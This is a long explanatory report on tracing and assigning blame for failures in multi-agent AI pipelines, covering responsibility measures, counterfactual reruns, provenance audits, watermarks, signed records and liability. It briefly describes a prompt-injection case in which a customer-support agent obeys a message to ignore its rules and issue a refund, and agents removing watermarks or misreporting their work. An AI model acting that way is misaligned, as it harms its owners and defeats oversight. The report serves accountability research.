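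Blameworthiness in this sense is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

blameworthiness = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

Suppose D sends an official figure without looking for a second source. Such figures are wrong 5% of the time, and L misses a wrong one 20% of the time. D's decision therefore causes a loss in 1% of the possible situations, with a degree of 1 in each, so its blameworthiness is 0.01. If the source had marked the figure as provisional, and 40% of provisional figures are wrong, the blameworthiness would be 0.08.

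The result depends on whose probabilities the investigator uses. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blameworthiness is zero by the doctor's own beliefs and high by the beliefs that a competent doctor should have had. The second standard is probably easier to apply to an AI agent, because a trace can show that D read the word "provisional" but can't reliably show how D interpreted it.

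Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also consider the cost of acting differently. For a single agent, they multiply the reduction in the chance of failure by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the better action and N sets how far cost counts as an excuse. If a check costing 5 would have cut the chance of failure from 10% to 2%, and N is 20, the blameworthiness is 0.08 × 15/20 = 0.06.

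Under this formula, everyone in some groups is almost blameless even though the group could easily have done better. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint would change nothing, and overfishes. Each gets almost no blame, though together they wiped out the fish. Ten reviewing agents are in much the same position if each skips a check because it is confident another will do it.

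Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They ask how much any set of members could have reduced the chance of failure by coordinating, and at what cost, and then divide the group's blameworthiness with the Shapley value. If coordination was practically impossible, there is little blame to divide. In one of their examples, a bill fails because five of seven committee members vote against it. The group's blameworthiness is 0.390 for two members with the same beliefs. Changing sides would have cost one of them 2,000 and the other 500. The first gets 0.073 of the group's blameworthiness, and the second gets 0.120.

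Some philosophers deny that blame can always be divided this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a measurable amount supplied by each. The comparison seems to fit a misunderstanding between two agents whose messages were each reasonable on their own.

### When later agents respond to earlier ones

In a chain of agents, changing one act also changes what the later agents see and do. This can make the standard definitions give strange results, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) show in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

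In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so at the first. If the assassin would have given up after missing that chance, the degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin would have used the second chance instead, two acts have to change for the victim to survive, so the degree falls to 1/2 and the more determined assassin is less responsible. Likewise, D would be less responsible for using a bad source if it would have used the same source when asked to try again. Triantafyllou and colleagues stop counting the agent's own further mistakes, which restores the degree to 1.

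In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that names only the assassin's act. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for problems like these changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method.

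They also warn that several causal models can describe the same agents equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If an investigator calculates the answer from a model instead of rerunning the job, the result depends partly on which model they chose.

### Four requirements no rule can meet

The same three researchers had earlier studied how to divide a team's shortfall, the gap between the best result it could have achieved and its actual result. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) prove that no rule can meet four requirements at once. Three are the Shapley axioms of efficiency, symmetry and the dummy player, applied to blame instead of pay. The fourth is performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent not get more blame for switching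 to behaviour that improves the team's result while the other agents' behaviour stays the same.

The Shapley value fails this last requirement, as a small example shows. L can either trust D's data or double-check all of it. Double-checking catches some errors but delays the report. Leaving A aside, the report's value is as follows:

| | L trusts D | L double-checks |
|---|---|---|
| D is careful | 90 | 60 |
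| D is careless | 30 | 40 |

Suppose D is careless. L's double-checking improves the report from 30 to 40 and reduces the shortfall from 60 to 50. The table below shows how three rules divide the shortfall.

| Rule | L trusts D: blame for L and D | L double-checks: blame for L and D |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 and 55 | 15 and 35 |
| Marginal contribution | 10 and 60 | 0 and 20 |
| Average participation | 13.3 and 30 | 8.3 and 15 |

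Under the Shapley value, L's blame triples because it double-checked the data, which was the right thing to do. This happens because the calculation also compares L's behaviour with what would have been best if D had been careful, and in that case double-checking would have wasted 30. An owner who paid penalties in proportion to this blame would do better to let L trust bad data.

Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. It rewards L for double-checking, but the shares add up to 70 in the first case, where the shortfall is 60, and to 20 in the second, where it is 50. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. For each group, it splits the shortfall that the group could have avoided equally among the members that matter, then averages over all groups. L's blame falls when L double-checks, and the total blame never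 exceeds the shortfall, but more than half of the 50 in the second case remains unassigned. The rule guarantees a version of performance monotonicity, but only if the same agents matter before and after the change.

For a developer who trains agents on blame scores, average participation looks like the better choice, because unassigned blame does little harm and a perverse incentive does a lot. But owners who have to cover a real loss of 50 cannot leave half of it unassigned.

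Triantafyllou and colleagues add a requirement called Blackstone consistency, under which an investigator's uncertainty about how the agents behaved must never increase an agent's blame. It is named after the jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet this requirement, their method gives each agent the lowest share of blame consistent with the evidence. In simulations, blame based on a single best estimate was typically too high. Their method never over-blamed any agent, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. D's owner could exploit that by keeping poor records, so a contract that adopted this method would also need to require a full trace.

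### Rerunning the job

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The equations give the answer in a small example, but on a real job it has to be estimated. The most direct way to do that is counterfactual replay.

1. Restore the job to its state just before the step in question, including messages, files and the condition of any tools.
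2. Change one thing, such as the figure that D sends.
3. Let the agents continue from there.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the job fails with the change and without it.

One successful rerun might be luck, and even twenty reruns give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If ten of them fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections to a step, then reruns the later steps. Where no program can execute those steps, the method predicts their outcome, which brings back the guesswork of reading a trace.

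### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for such experiments. It can make five changes at a chosen step: have the same model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the earlier messages, or switch to another model from that point on. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Its mistake is the decision in the second step, although the damage occurs when it issues the refund in the third.

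To find such a step, the tool goes through the trace and, at each step, keeps everything earlier unchanged, has the model choose again, and runs the job forward several times. This alone can mislead, because choosing again at an early, harmless step also gives every later agent another chance to avoid its mistake. Suppose D picks a bad source 40% of the time, and a bad source always ruins the report unless L checks the figure. The table shows how often a failed report would fail again.

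| Rerun starts from | L never checks | L checks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| L's instructions to D | 40% | 20% |
| D's choice of source | 40% | 20% |
| L's writing of the report | 100% | 50% |

L's instructions seem to matter as much as D's choice, though they had nothing to do with the error. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. If L never checks, that step is D's choice of source. If L checks half the time, it is L's writing, which was the last chance to catch the error. Under this rule, blame tends to fall on the last agent that might have caught an error, rather than on the first agent that made one, as in the usual definition of a decisive error.

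Letting the same model choose again also cannot expose a mistake it makes every time. If D always picks the bad source, every rerun from its choice contains the same error, and D appears to have had no effect. To find the mistake, the investigator has to force a different action, which requires knowing what D should have done.

#### Sharing blame between steps

When a failure needs two mistakes, single-step tests count it twice or miss it. If the other mistake stays in place, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. If the model also chooses again at the other step and usually gets it right, each effect is close to 0. Shah's second method uses the Shapley value to split the effect between the two steps, where v(S) is the chance of failure when the steps in S stay as they were and the model chooses again at all the others. The method averages each step's effect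 over random orders, as in estimates of an agent's credit.

Shah tested the method on a simple artificial model with three steps, in which failure required mistakes at two of them. The exact total to divide was 0.91. The method gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing, for a total of 0.909. In another artificial model, the single-step method correctly found the one step that mattered.

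These tests show that the calculations work when the true causes are known and simple. Shah did not measure accuracy on real agent failures, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. Rerunning a job with real tools could send an email twice or place a second order, and Shah leaves that problem out of scope. The Shapley method also takes a lot of computation. A 20-step trace, with 50 random orders and ten runs per estimate, needs about 10,000 partial reruns.

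### Checking that a rerun starts from the same place

A replay is informative only if the restored job matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who labels a finished trace by reading it cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want claims about causes to rest on executed reruns, or on a method validated against them. They also want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely the restored state behaves like the original when nobody changes anything. Several methods execute reruns, including Causal Agent Replay and the one behind *Who&When Pro*, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported such a measurement.

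Their experiment shows how a restored state can go wrong without anyone noticing. They took 24 states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, saved each one, and checked that the restored copy was identical byte for byte. A fixed script, with no language model involved, then continued the job from each restored copy. The table shows how many of these continuations differed from the original run.

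| How the rerun started | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job again with the same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy plus position in the random stream | 0 | 0 |

A program draws its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed. The saved copies did not include the original run's position in this sequence, so the restored runs drew different numbers and their tools failed at different moments. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so the error showed up only in a comparison with the original run or with a fresh run of the same steps.

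The job's final result never changed in this experiment because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. The experiment therefore shows that a common check can miss a faulty restoration, but it does not show that any published finding about blame is wrong. A language model might change its plan after an extra tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure that.

An exact rerun may be impossible when another company runs the model. When researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. With a hosted model, the investigator has to compare failure rates, using unchanged reruns as a control. Suppose the market report fails in 70% of unchanged reruns and 20% of reruns with D's figure corrected. The correction reduced the failure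 rate by 50 percentage points. Someone who compared the 20% only with the original failure, treating it as a 100% failure rate, would put the reduction at 80 points.

If D put a wrong figure in a shared database as well as in a message to L, a rerun that corrects only the message leaves the error in the database, where L may find it again. That rerun measures the effect of the message. To measure the effect of D's whole mistake, the investigator has to correct both copies or restart the job from a point before D made it.

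### Failures inherited from earlier work

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to separate an agent's own failures from those it inherited. They collected 100 chains of related software bugs, 304 bugs in all, that human developers had fixed one after another. Seven models worked through the chains under two main conditions. In one, the researchers reset the code before each bug to include the human developers' correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In the other, the agent had to build on the code left by its own earlier attempts, with no memory of writing it.

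Across all models and settings, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when given correct code and 36.5% when given inherited code. With GPT-5.5, the gap grew along the chain.

| Place in the chain | Correct earlier code | Inherited code |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

Success rose along the chain when the earlier code was correct, so the later bugs were not harder. Letting agents keep their memory of the earlier work raised average success only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

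Jin and colleagues then looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs in the simplest setting. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Among those they could trace to a single shared file, the earlier attempt had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later fix was correct but failed its test because the rest of the earlier fix was missing.

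Blaming the agent working on the failed bug would overlook the earlier work in about half of these cases. The exact proportion is uncertain because a model can pass one run and fail the next by chance. Counting the bugs that agents fixed on inherited code but not on correct code would help estimate how many of the 318 to expect from chance.

Earlier work may not be the only cause. A more thorough agent might have noticed the missing changes and made them, just as L could have checked D's figure. Both agents would then pass the but-for test. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that some tests require things that were not in the earlier bug reports, so some of the earlier agents may have had no way to know better.

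The researchers could reset the code because human developers had already written correct fixes. An investigator running the same test on a failed market report would have to find the correct figure and every place where L used the wrong one.

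## Tracing a subcontractor's flaw after the lead agent has merged the work

A reliable copy of what the subcontractor sent makes it much easier to find every place where the lead agent used a wrong figure from it. With that copy and the lead agent's own records, an investigator can often trace the figure into the finished report and tell which of the two agents made the mistake. An investigator who has only the report may be able to work out who wrote a passage, but can rarely show who introduced a wrong number.

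### What merging does to a wrong figure

Suppose D reports that the market grew from 400 million to 480 million in a year. The first figure is right, but the second should have been 420 million. What L does with D's message determines how much evidence of the error remains.

L may copy D's sentence, including the number 480, into the report word for word. Anyone who looks up the size of the market can then find the error, and the wording may help to identify D.

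If L paraphrases the sentence, for example as "a market approaching half a billion", the claim is still wrong but the words are L's. A reader can no longer tell whether D sent a wrong number or L exaggerated a correct one.

D's flaw is harder to trace when L reports only a result calculated from D's figures. For example, L might report that the market grew by 20%, when it really grew by 5%, from 400 to 420. D could have caused the error by supplying 480 instead of 420, but L could also have misread a correct 420 as 480, or compared 420 with a wrong starting figure of 350. The report would be the same in all three cases, because it includes neither of D's figures.

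L may also drop some of D's work. If D marked the 480 as provisional and L left out the warning, the report looks the same as if D had never given one. The 480 can still do harm even if L cuts it from the final draft. L might already have decided to recommend entering the market because of it, and the recommendation would remain with nothing in the text to connect it to D.

| What L did | Evidence in the report | What a copy of D's message adds |
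|---|---|---|
| Copied the sentence | The wrong number in D's words | Proof that D sent it |
| Paraphrased it | A wrong claim in L's words | Whether L changed the meaning |
| Calculated with it | A growth rate of 20% | Whether the input or the arithmetic was wrong |
| Dropped the warning | None | Proof that D gave a warning |
| Dropped the figure | A recommendation without its reason | A possible reason for the recommendation |

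A copy of the subcontractor's message does not prove that the lead agent relied on it, since the lead agent could have found the same wrong number elsewhere. To show reliance, an investigator needs the lead agent's own records or a rerun of the job without the subcontractor's figure.

### Following the figure through the records

When the records survive, a language model can help search them. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which turns the trace of a failed job into a graph showing which steps supplied information to which others.

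1. A language model splits the trace into subtasks and lists what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It links the steps. Each link between two steps records the exact output of the earlier one and the input of the later one.
3. It describes what a correct result for each subtask would have looked like, because a trace normally contains no such standard. Starting from the last subtask, it looks for results that fall short, and then for the agents and steps that produced them.
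4. It follows the wrong information back to the first step that received sound inputs and produced a wrong result. It ignores errors that a later agent corrected.

For the market report, CHIEF would start from the 20% and find that L had divided 480 by 400. The arithmetic is right, so CHIEF would check D's message next. If the message contained 480 but D's records show a source that gave 420, the error began with D. If the message contained 420, the error began with L.

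CHIEF also has a rule for agents that get stuck in a loop. If L keeps sending D the same request despite repeated errors, the blame goes to L. If L tries new approaches and D still fails each time, the blame goes to D.

Without access to the correct answer, CHIEF named the right agent in 72.4% of the long Who&When traces and 68.8% of the short ones. It found the right step in 29.3% of the long traces and 45.6% of the short ones. Claude Opus 5 has since found somewhat more of the faulty steps just by reading the traces, so newer models may need CHIEF's graph less.

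In a test where the model also had the correct answer, using the graph alone lowered its accuracy at naming the agent at fault on long traces from 50.0% to 37.9%. Adding the backward search and the checks for inherited errors raised accuracy to 77.6%. Wang and colleagues warn that the language model may add a false link to the graph, which can lead the search to the wrong agent.

#### Checking how the lead agent used what it received

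A link from D to L shows that L used D's figure, but not that L used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a team had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Quincy and Honolulu, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the answer to its source would lead to the program, which had made no error.

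BLADE therefore audits individual handoffs using Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Jev estimates which earlier step each step mainly relied on, and BLADE selects up to two likely sources. Jev then compares each source with what the receiving agent did and picks one of nine labels. Five of these labels would apply to the market report as follows.

| What D sent | What L did | Label | Where the error began |
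|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | Printed 480 | Misinterpretation | L |
| A rough estimate of 480, marked as such | Printed 480 as an established fact | Unverified adoption | L, for dropping the caution |
| Last year's 400, correctly dated | Used it as this year's figure | Inapplicable use | L |
| 480, although D's source gave 420 | Printed 480 | Propagation | D |
| 480, although D's source gave 420 | Checked it and printed 420 | Correction | D, but L repaired it |

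The other four labels cover faithful use, a correction that introduces a new error, a source that the agent did not use, and cases where the trace does not show what happened. Finally, Jev rereads the whole trace, using the links and any suspicious labels as hints, and names the decisive error. It may choose a step that the audit did not flag.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed jobs in five sets, without giving it the correct answers. Averaged over the sets, it identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6%. Jev scored 60.3% and 52.0% on the same traces without the extra evidence.

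The labels accounted for more of the improvement than the links. In the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested them separately, links alone changed step accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points, and adding the labels raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points. Knowing where information came from therefore helped only a little unless the model also checked how the next agent had used it.

Most of the 1,228 failures had planted errors, which are easier to find. On the natural failures in Who&When, BLADE found the right step in 31.0% of the long traces and 54.0% of the short ones. Its labels were also less informative there. Decisions that BLADE flagged as likely new errors were the decisive ones 59.5% of the time in the largest planted set, but only 11.9% of the time in Who&When, where decisions without that flag were decisive 5.2% of the time. A flag on L's handling of D's data is therefore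 a good reason to look at that handoff first, but it is weak grounds for docking L's pay.

BLADE also depends on how far back the records go. If L's trace contains D's message but not D's source, the trace may contain nothing that contradicts the 480, and the audit could reasonably label L's use of the figure as faithful. That would help to clear L of misreading D, but someone would still have to check the figure against an outside source to discover that D was wrong.

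### Identifying authors from the finished text

If the records are gone or L's owner refuses to share them, the client could try to identify the authors by style. Venkatraman, Tripto and Lee (2024) tested this in *CollabStory* on 32,503 stories that five open models from different organisations had written alone or in turns. They trained classifiers to identify the writers and measured the classifiers' performance by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

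The better classifiers scored above 0.8 at deciding whether two consecutive sentences had the same author. They did worse at naming the author of a passage, scoring between 0.6 and 0.75, even though each passage had only one author. They also had trouble telling how many models had written a story.

Those models are now old, but a merged report is harder to attribute for other reasons. Each model in CollabStory wrote its own block of text, and no lead agent rewrote the blocks afterwards. The models also differed from one another. If L, D and A all run on the same model, there may be no difference in style to detect.

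#### Marks in the choice of words

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that deliberately makes the agents' writing differ. It gives each agent a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words.

1. As an agent writes, its key and the preceding token determine which possible next tokens become slightly more likely and which slightly less. The preferences change from token to token, so a reader doesn't notice a favourite word.
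2. An auditor holds a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token in the finished text, the auditor calculates a score xⱼ(a), which is higher if agent a's key favoured token j.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1.

4. The key with the highest average indicates the author. The auditor places a boundary where the gap between the leading key and the next one shifts, and assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

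One token is almost no evidence, because any agent might have chosen it. Nian and colleagues use a window of 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, over which the right key's average tends to be clearly positive while the other keys' averages stay near zero.

In tests with four to six agents, all running the same small Llama model, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the text but not the keys, got less than 33% right. That comparison overstates how much the marks help, because a simpler statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent got 73% to 77% right without the marks.

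The method's accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 86.0% when the auditor's registry held 12 keys for a team of four. The marks made no clear difference to the agents' scores on 100 arithmetic expressions and 100 school mathematics problems.

#### From authorship to blame

Nian and colleagues then tested whether the marks could help assign blame. They removed the agents' names from failed Who&When jobs and had a small model identify the agent at fault. Its accuracy fell from between 35% and 54%, depending on the method, to at most 4.2%. When they used the marks to restore the names, accuracy rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

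That is a large improvement from near zero, but it is not yet accurate enough to be useful in a payment dispute. Wang and colleagues found that picking one of a team's agents at random was right 29.1% of the time on the short Who&When traces, which Nian and colleagues mainly used in their test. A stronger model would probably make better use of the restored names, but Nian and colleagues did not test one.

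The marks would also be of limited use for tracing D's wrong figure. A long paragraph that L copies from D keeps D's mark, but if L copies only the number 480 into its own sentence, the number is too short to identify D, and the surrounding words have L's mark. The same is true of the 20% growth rate that L calculated. The auditor would correctly conclude that L wrote the sentence but would not learn where the number came from.

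Paraphrasing weakens the marks. Translating the text into another language and back lowered token accuracy by about 2% for French and about 5% for Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by nearly 6%. These changes were fairly mild, and the auditor knew the true boundaries between agents. Nian and colleagues report that heavier rewriting gradually erodes the marks. If L rewrites everything with its own marked model, the new text will mostly be traced to L.

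The method also assumes that the agents are honest. A dishonest L could remove D's mark by rewriting the text with an unmarked model. If L obtained D's key, it might be able to write a false passage that appeared to come from D. Nian and colleagues leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope.

Even a perfect mark would show only which agent wrote the text. A might have written the sentence containing 480 because D supplied the number. To assign blame, the investigator also needs to know what each agent received.

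### Records to make before the merge

The owners can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing on which records to keep before L starts merging. Several of these records use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that changing the file changes the code.

| Record | What it establishes | What a dishonest L could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of D's file, held by a third party | The file has not changed since D deposited the hash | Claim that D sent a different file |
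| Delivery record signed by D and L | D released this exact file, and L accepted the record for this job | Misuse the file and alter the records of its own later steps |
| Linked record of all handoffs | No required handoff is missing or out of order | Build a false set of records, if L also controls the reference hash |
| Acceptance test at delivery | The part tested met the agreed standard | Introduce an error after the test |
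| Version history | Which account made each change | Rewrite the history, if L controls it |
| Agent identifier attached to a file | Which agent produced the file | Paste the text into a new file without the identifier |

#### Hashes and signatures

A hash protects D against later changes to its file. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that if a file's hash matches one its owner committed to earlier, the file is almost certainly the same, byte for byte. The paper recommends storing the hash outside the control of whoever runs the agents, which D can do without revealing its data. But D could also cheat by depositing the hash of a correct file and sending L a wrong one, so the owners need a record that both sides accept.

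Liu and Yu (2026) propose such a record in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The software that runs an agent, rather than the agent itself, signs a hash of each output. When work passes between firms, both sign a record of the output's hash and the job it belongs to. Someone who steals D's signing key still can't attach false work to a job from L without L's signature.

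The signatures prove who released the file and who accepted it, but not that its figures are correct. Two firms that collude can also sign a false record, and one firm can rewrite the records of steps that took place entirely among its own agents. L alone therefore could not change the record of what D delivered, but it could change its own record of how it calculated the 20%.

In a test with 30 tasks, the two signatures added little time, raising the average per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. But the firm that assigns the work must be online to sign, and if it refuses, the handoff fails.

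#### Complete chains of handoffs

L could also hide a handoff by leaving it out of the record. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracking how a person's instructions pass from agent to agent, numbers each handoff so that a gap reveals a missing entry. Numbering alone would not reveal that someone had removed the last entry.

*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) checks the whole chain against a list of required steps. In its example, an insurance claim must rest on a laboratory result, the result must rest on a doctor's order, and the order must start with a human doctor. The system calculates a hash for each event and each link between events, then combines them all into one reference hash. An auditor can later recalculate the reference hash without access to the agents and check that every required step is there and in the right order. A similar list for the market report could require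 L's brief, D's data and A's analysis before the final report.

The system accepted two valid sets of records and rejected all 13 that Alshammari and Bahsi had altered. The test was small and covered only the changes they chose. The auditor must also get the reference hash from a trusted source, because if L controls it, L can invent a consistent set of records and calculate a matching hash. Even a complete chain does not show which agent caused a failure.

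It helps if the agent that does the work does not also keep the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, uses separate software, which the agent does not control, to record where each file came from. This protects against an agent that misreports its own work, but it does less to protect D from L's owner, who may control both the agent and the recording software.

#### Warnings and identifiers

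The signed record should also include D's warning that a figure is provisional. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a short statement to each handoff, in which the agent lists its claims about its work and what it could not verify. Current protocols between agents have no field for this evidence. If D and L both signed the statement, L could not later deny receiving the warning.

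Identifiers can also be stored inside a file. *AI Identity* (2026) describes C2PA, a standard for signed records that state which model produced or changed a file, what inputs it had, and what edits followed. This works as long as L passes on the file itself. When L copies a paragraph or a number into a new report, the report lacks the signed record unless L's software carries it over.

#### Acceptance tests and version histories

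An acceptance test is the only one of these records that checks quality. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which a successful check at delivery closes the subcontractor's task, triggers payment and establishes the basis for liability. The result also separates errors made before the merge from those made after it. If D's file contained 420 when it passed the test and the report contains 480, the error arose after delivery.

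A sample test can easily miss an error. Suppose D delivers 200 figures and a third party checks 20 at random. If one figure is wrong, the test has a 10% chance of finding it. If ten are wrong, it has a 66% chance of finding at least one. A passed test is therefore good evidence that D's data is not full of errors, but weak evidence that any particular figure is right. The signed file is still necessary because it shows whether the 480 was already in D's delivery.

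Code is easier to trace than a report because programmers normally keep a version history that records which account made each change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that clients can also follow a job's progress by watching this history. A listing of who last changed each line can mislead, however. If L only reformats a line that D wrote, the listing shows L's name, and the investigator has to check earlier versions to find D.

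A version history also helps less when the flaw is an omission, as with the incomplete fixes in ChainSWE, because there is no faulty line to trace.

### What traceability does to incentives

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a product fails and either a supplier's part or the assembly could be at fault. *Performance measurement and design in supply chains* (2001) models a buyer who inspects a supplier's part and then does further work on it. The contract can penalise internal failures, which the buyer finds during inspection, and external failures, which appear in the finished product.

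A contract that covers both kinds of failure can achieve the first-best outcome, which is as good as if nobody had anything to hide, when the parts do separate jobs in the product but not when they depend on each other. With dependent parts, external failures become less useful for judging the supplier, while internal failures remain as useful as before. In the model, it is then often better to base the contract on internal failures.

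A report with a separate data appendix is close to the first kind of product, while a forecast that combines data and analysis is closer to the second. Suppose L multiplies D's market size of 480 million by A's expected share of 10% and forecasts sales of 48 million, but actual sales are 42 million. The market may have been 420 million with a share of 10%, or 480 million with a share of 8.75%. L's owner can't tell from the poor forecast alone whether D or A was wrong, and would do better to judge D by a test of the data at delivery than by the success of the forecast.

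Better tracing can also improve the work itself. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a food supply chain of farms, marketers and consumers, in which farms and marketers can each make food unsafe. When unsafe food is easier to trace, both farms and marketers expect to pay more for the harm they cause, so they have a stronger reason to prevent it.

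Pouliot and Sumner also find that poor tracing between consumers and marketers weakens the incentives of farms further up the chain. Poor tracing between the client and L can likewise weaken the incentives of D's owner. Suppose D's owner saves 20 by skipping checks, and skipping them causes the client to lose 60. The client has an 80% chance of showing that L's report caused the loss, and L then has a 50% chance of tracing the error to D. If D's owner must repay the loss whenever both succeed, it expects to pay 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24, so it would lose money overall by skipping the checks. If the client's chance falls to 60%, D's owner expects to pay only 18 and gains by skipping them, even though L's chance of tracing the error to D is still 50%.

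In the model, food safety also declines as the number of farms and marketers grows. Data quality may decline similarly when a lead agent blends data from many suppliers and each has only a small chance of being identified as the source of a flaw.

Traceability benefits careful suppliers too. The earlier working paper, *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (2006), points out that traceability helps a firm document that it did not cause the harm. D's owner therefore has good reason to want signed deliveries if D's data is usually sound. L's owner has mixed interests, because the records that would help it recover a loss from D would also show when L had misused correct data.

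## Who bears the loss when the delivered work does harm

Signed records may prove that D sent the wrong figure, but the client still has to recover its 60 from someone, and D has no money of its own. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, so it has no legal duties and nobody can sue it. An agent may control a payment account, but the money in it belongs to a person or firm. The loss must therefore fall on one of the agents' owners, another firm such as an agent's developer, or the client.

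Mukherjee and Chang give an example in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright holder cannot sue any of the agents. The user can argue that a general request for a report was too remote from the copying, and the developer can argue that the agent is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map the causal links between people, firms and agents and use the map to apportion fault, so that people cannot use an agent's autonomy to avoid responsibility.

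### Who pays the 60 under each rule

Suppose D's owner was careless in supplying the wrong figure and L's owner was careless in not checking it. If a court assigns two thirds of the fault to D's owner and one third to L's, D's owner bears 40 of the 60 lost and L's owner bears 20. These shares must add up to the whole loss, but the degrees of responsibility used to analyse causes need not add up to a fixed total.

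The client's simplest claim is against L's owner, under their contract. If the contract promised accurate figures, L's owner broke it, no matter who supplied the wrong figure. If it promised only reasonable care, the client has to show that L's owner was careless.

If both owners are legally liable to the client for the same loss, a court may hold them jointly and severally liable. The client can then collect the full 60 from either owner, though not more than 60 in total. An owner that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. Under proportionate liability, the client can collect only 20 from L's owner and must seek the other 40 from D's owner.

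The owners can also change the final split by contract. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's loss. D's owner might promise to repay L's owner for any loss that results from bad data, even if L should have caught the error.

The table shows who finally bears the 60, assuming that an insolvent owner pays nothing.

| Rule | D's owner can pay | D's owner is insolvent | Nobody can identify D's owner |
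|---|---|---|---|
| L's owner pays everything and recovers nothing | L 60 | L 60 | L 60 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | L 20, D 40 | L 60 | L 60 |
| Proportionate shares | L 20, D 40 | L 20, client 40 | L 20, client 40 |
| L's owner pays, with a full indemnity from D's owner | D 60 | L 60 | L 60 |

Joint and several liability and proportionate shares give the same result when D's owner can pay. When it can't, L's owner bears the unpaid 40 under joint and several liability, and the client bears it under proportionate shares. The holder of an indemnity can likewise recover no more than the assets of the firm that gave it.

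The last column could apply if L's agent bought the data from an account opened under a false name. A court might also refuse to assign a share of fault to a supplier that nobody can identify. L's owner would then pay the full 60, even under proportionate shares.

The two middle rows apply only if the client has a claim against D's owner. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other, so for a bad market report, the client's contract with L's owner is likely to matter most.

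### Selecting and supervising other agents

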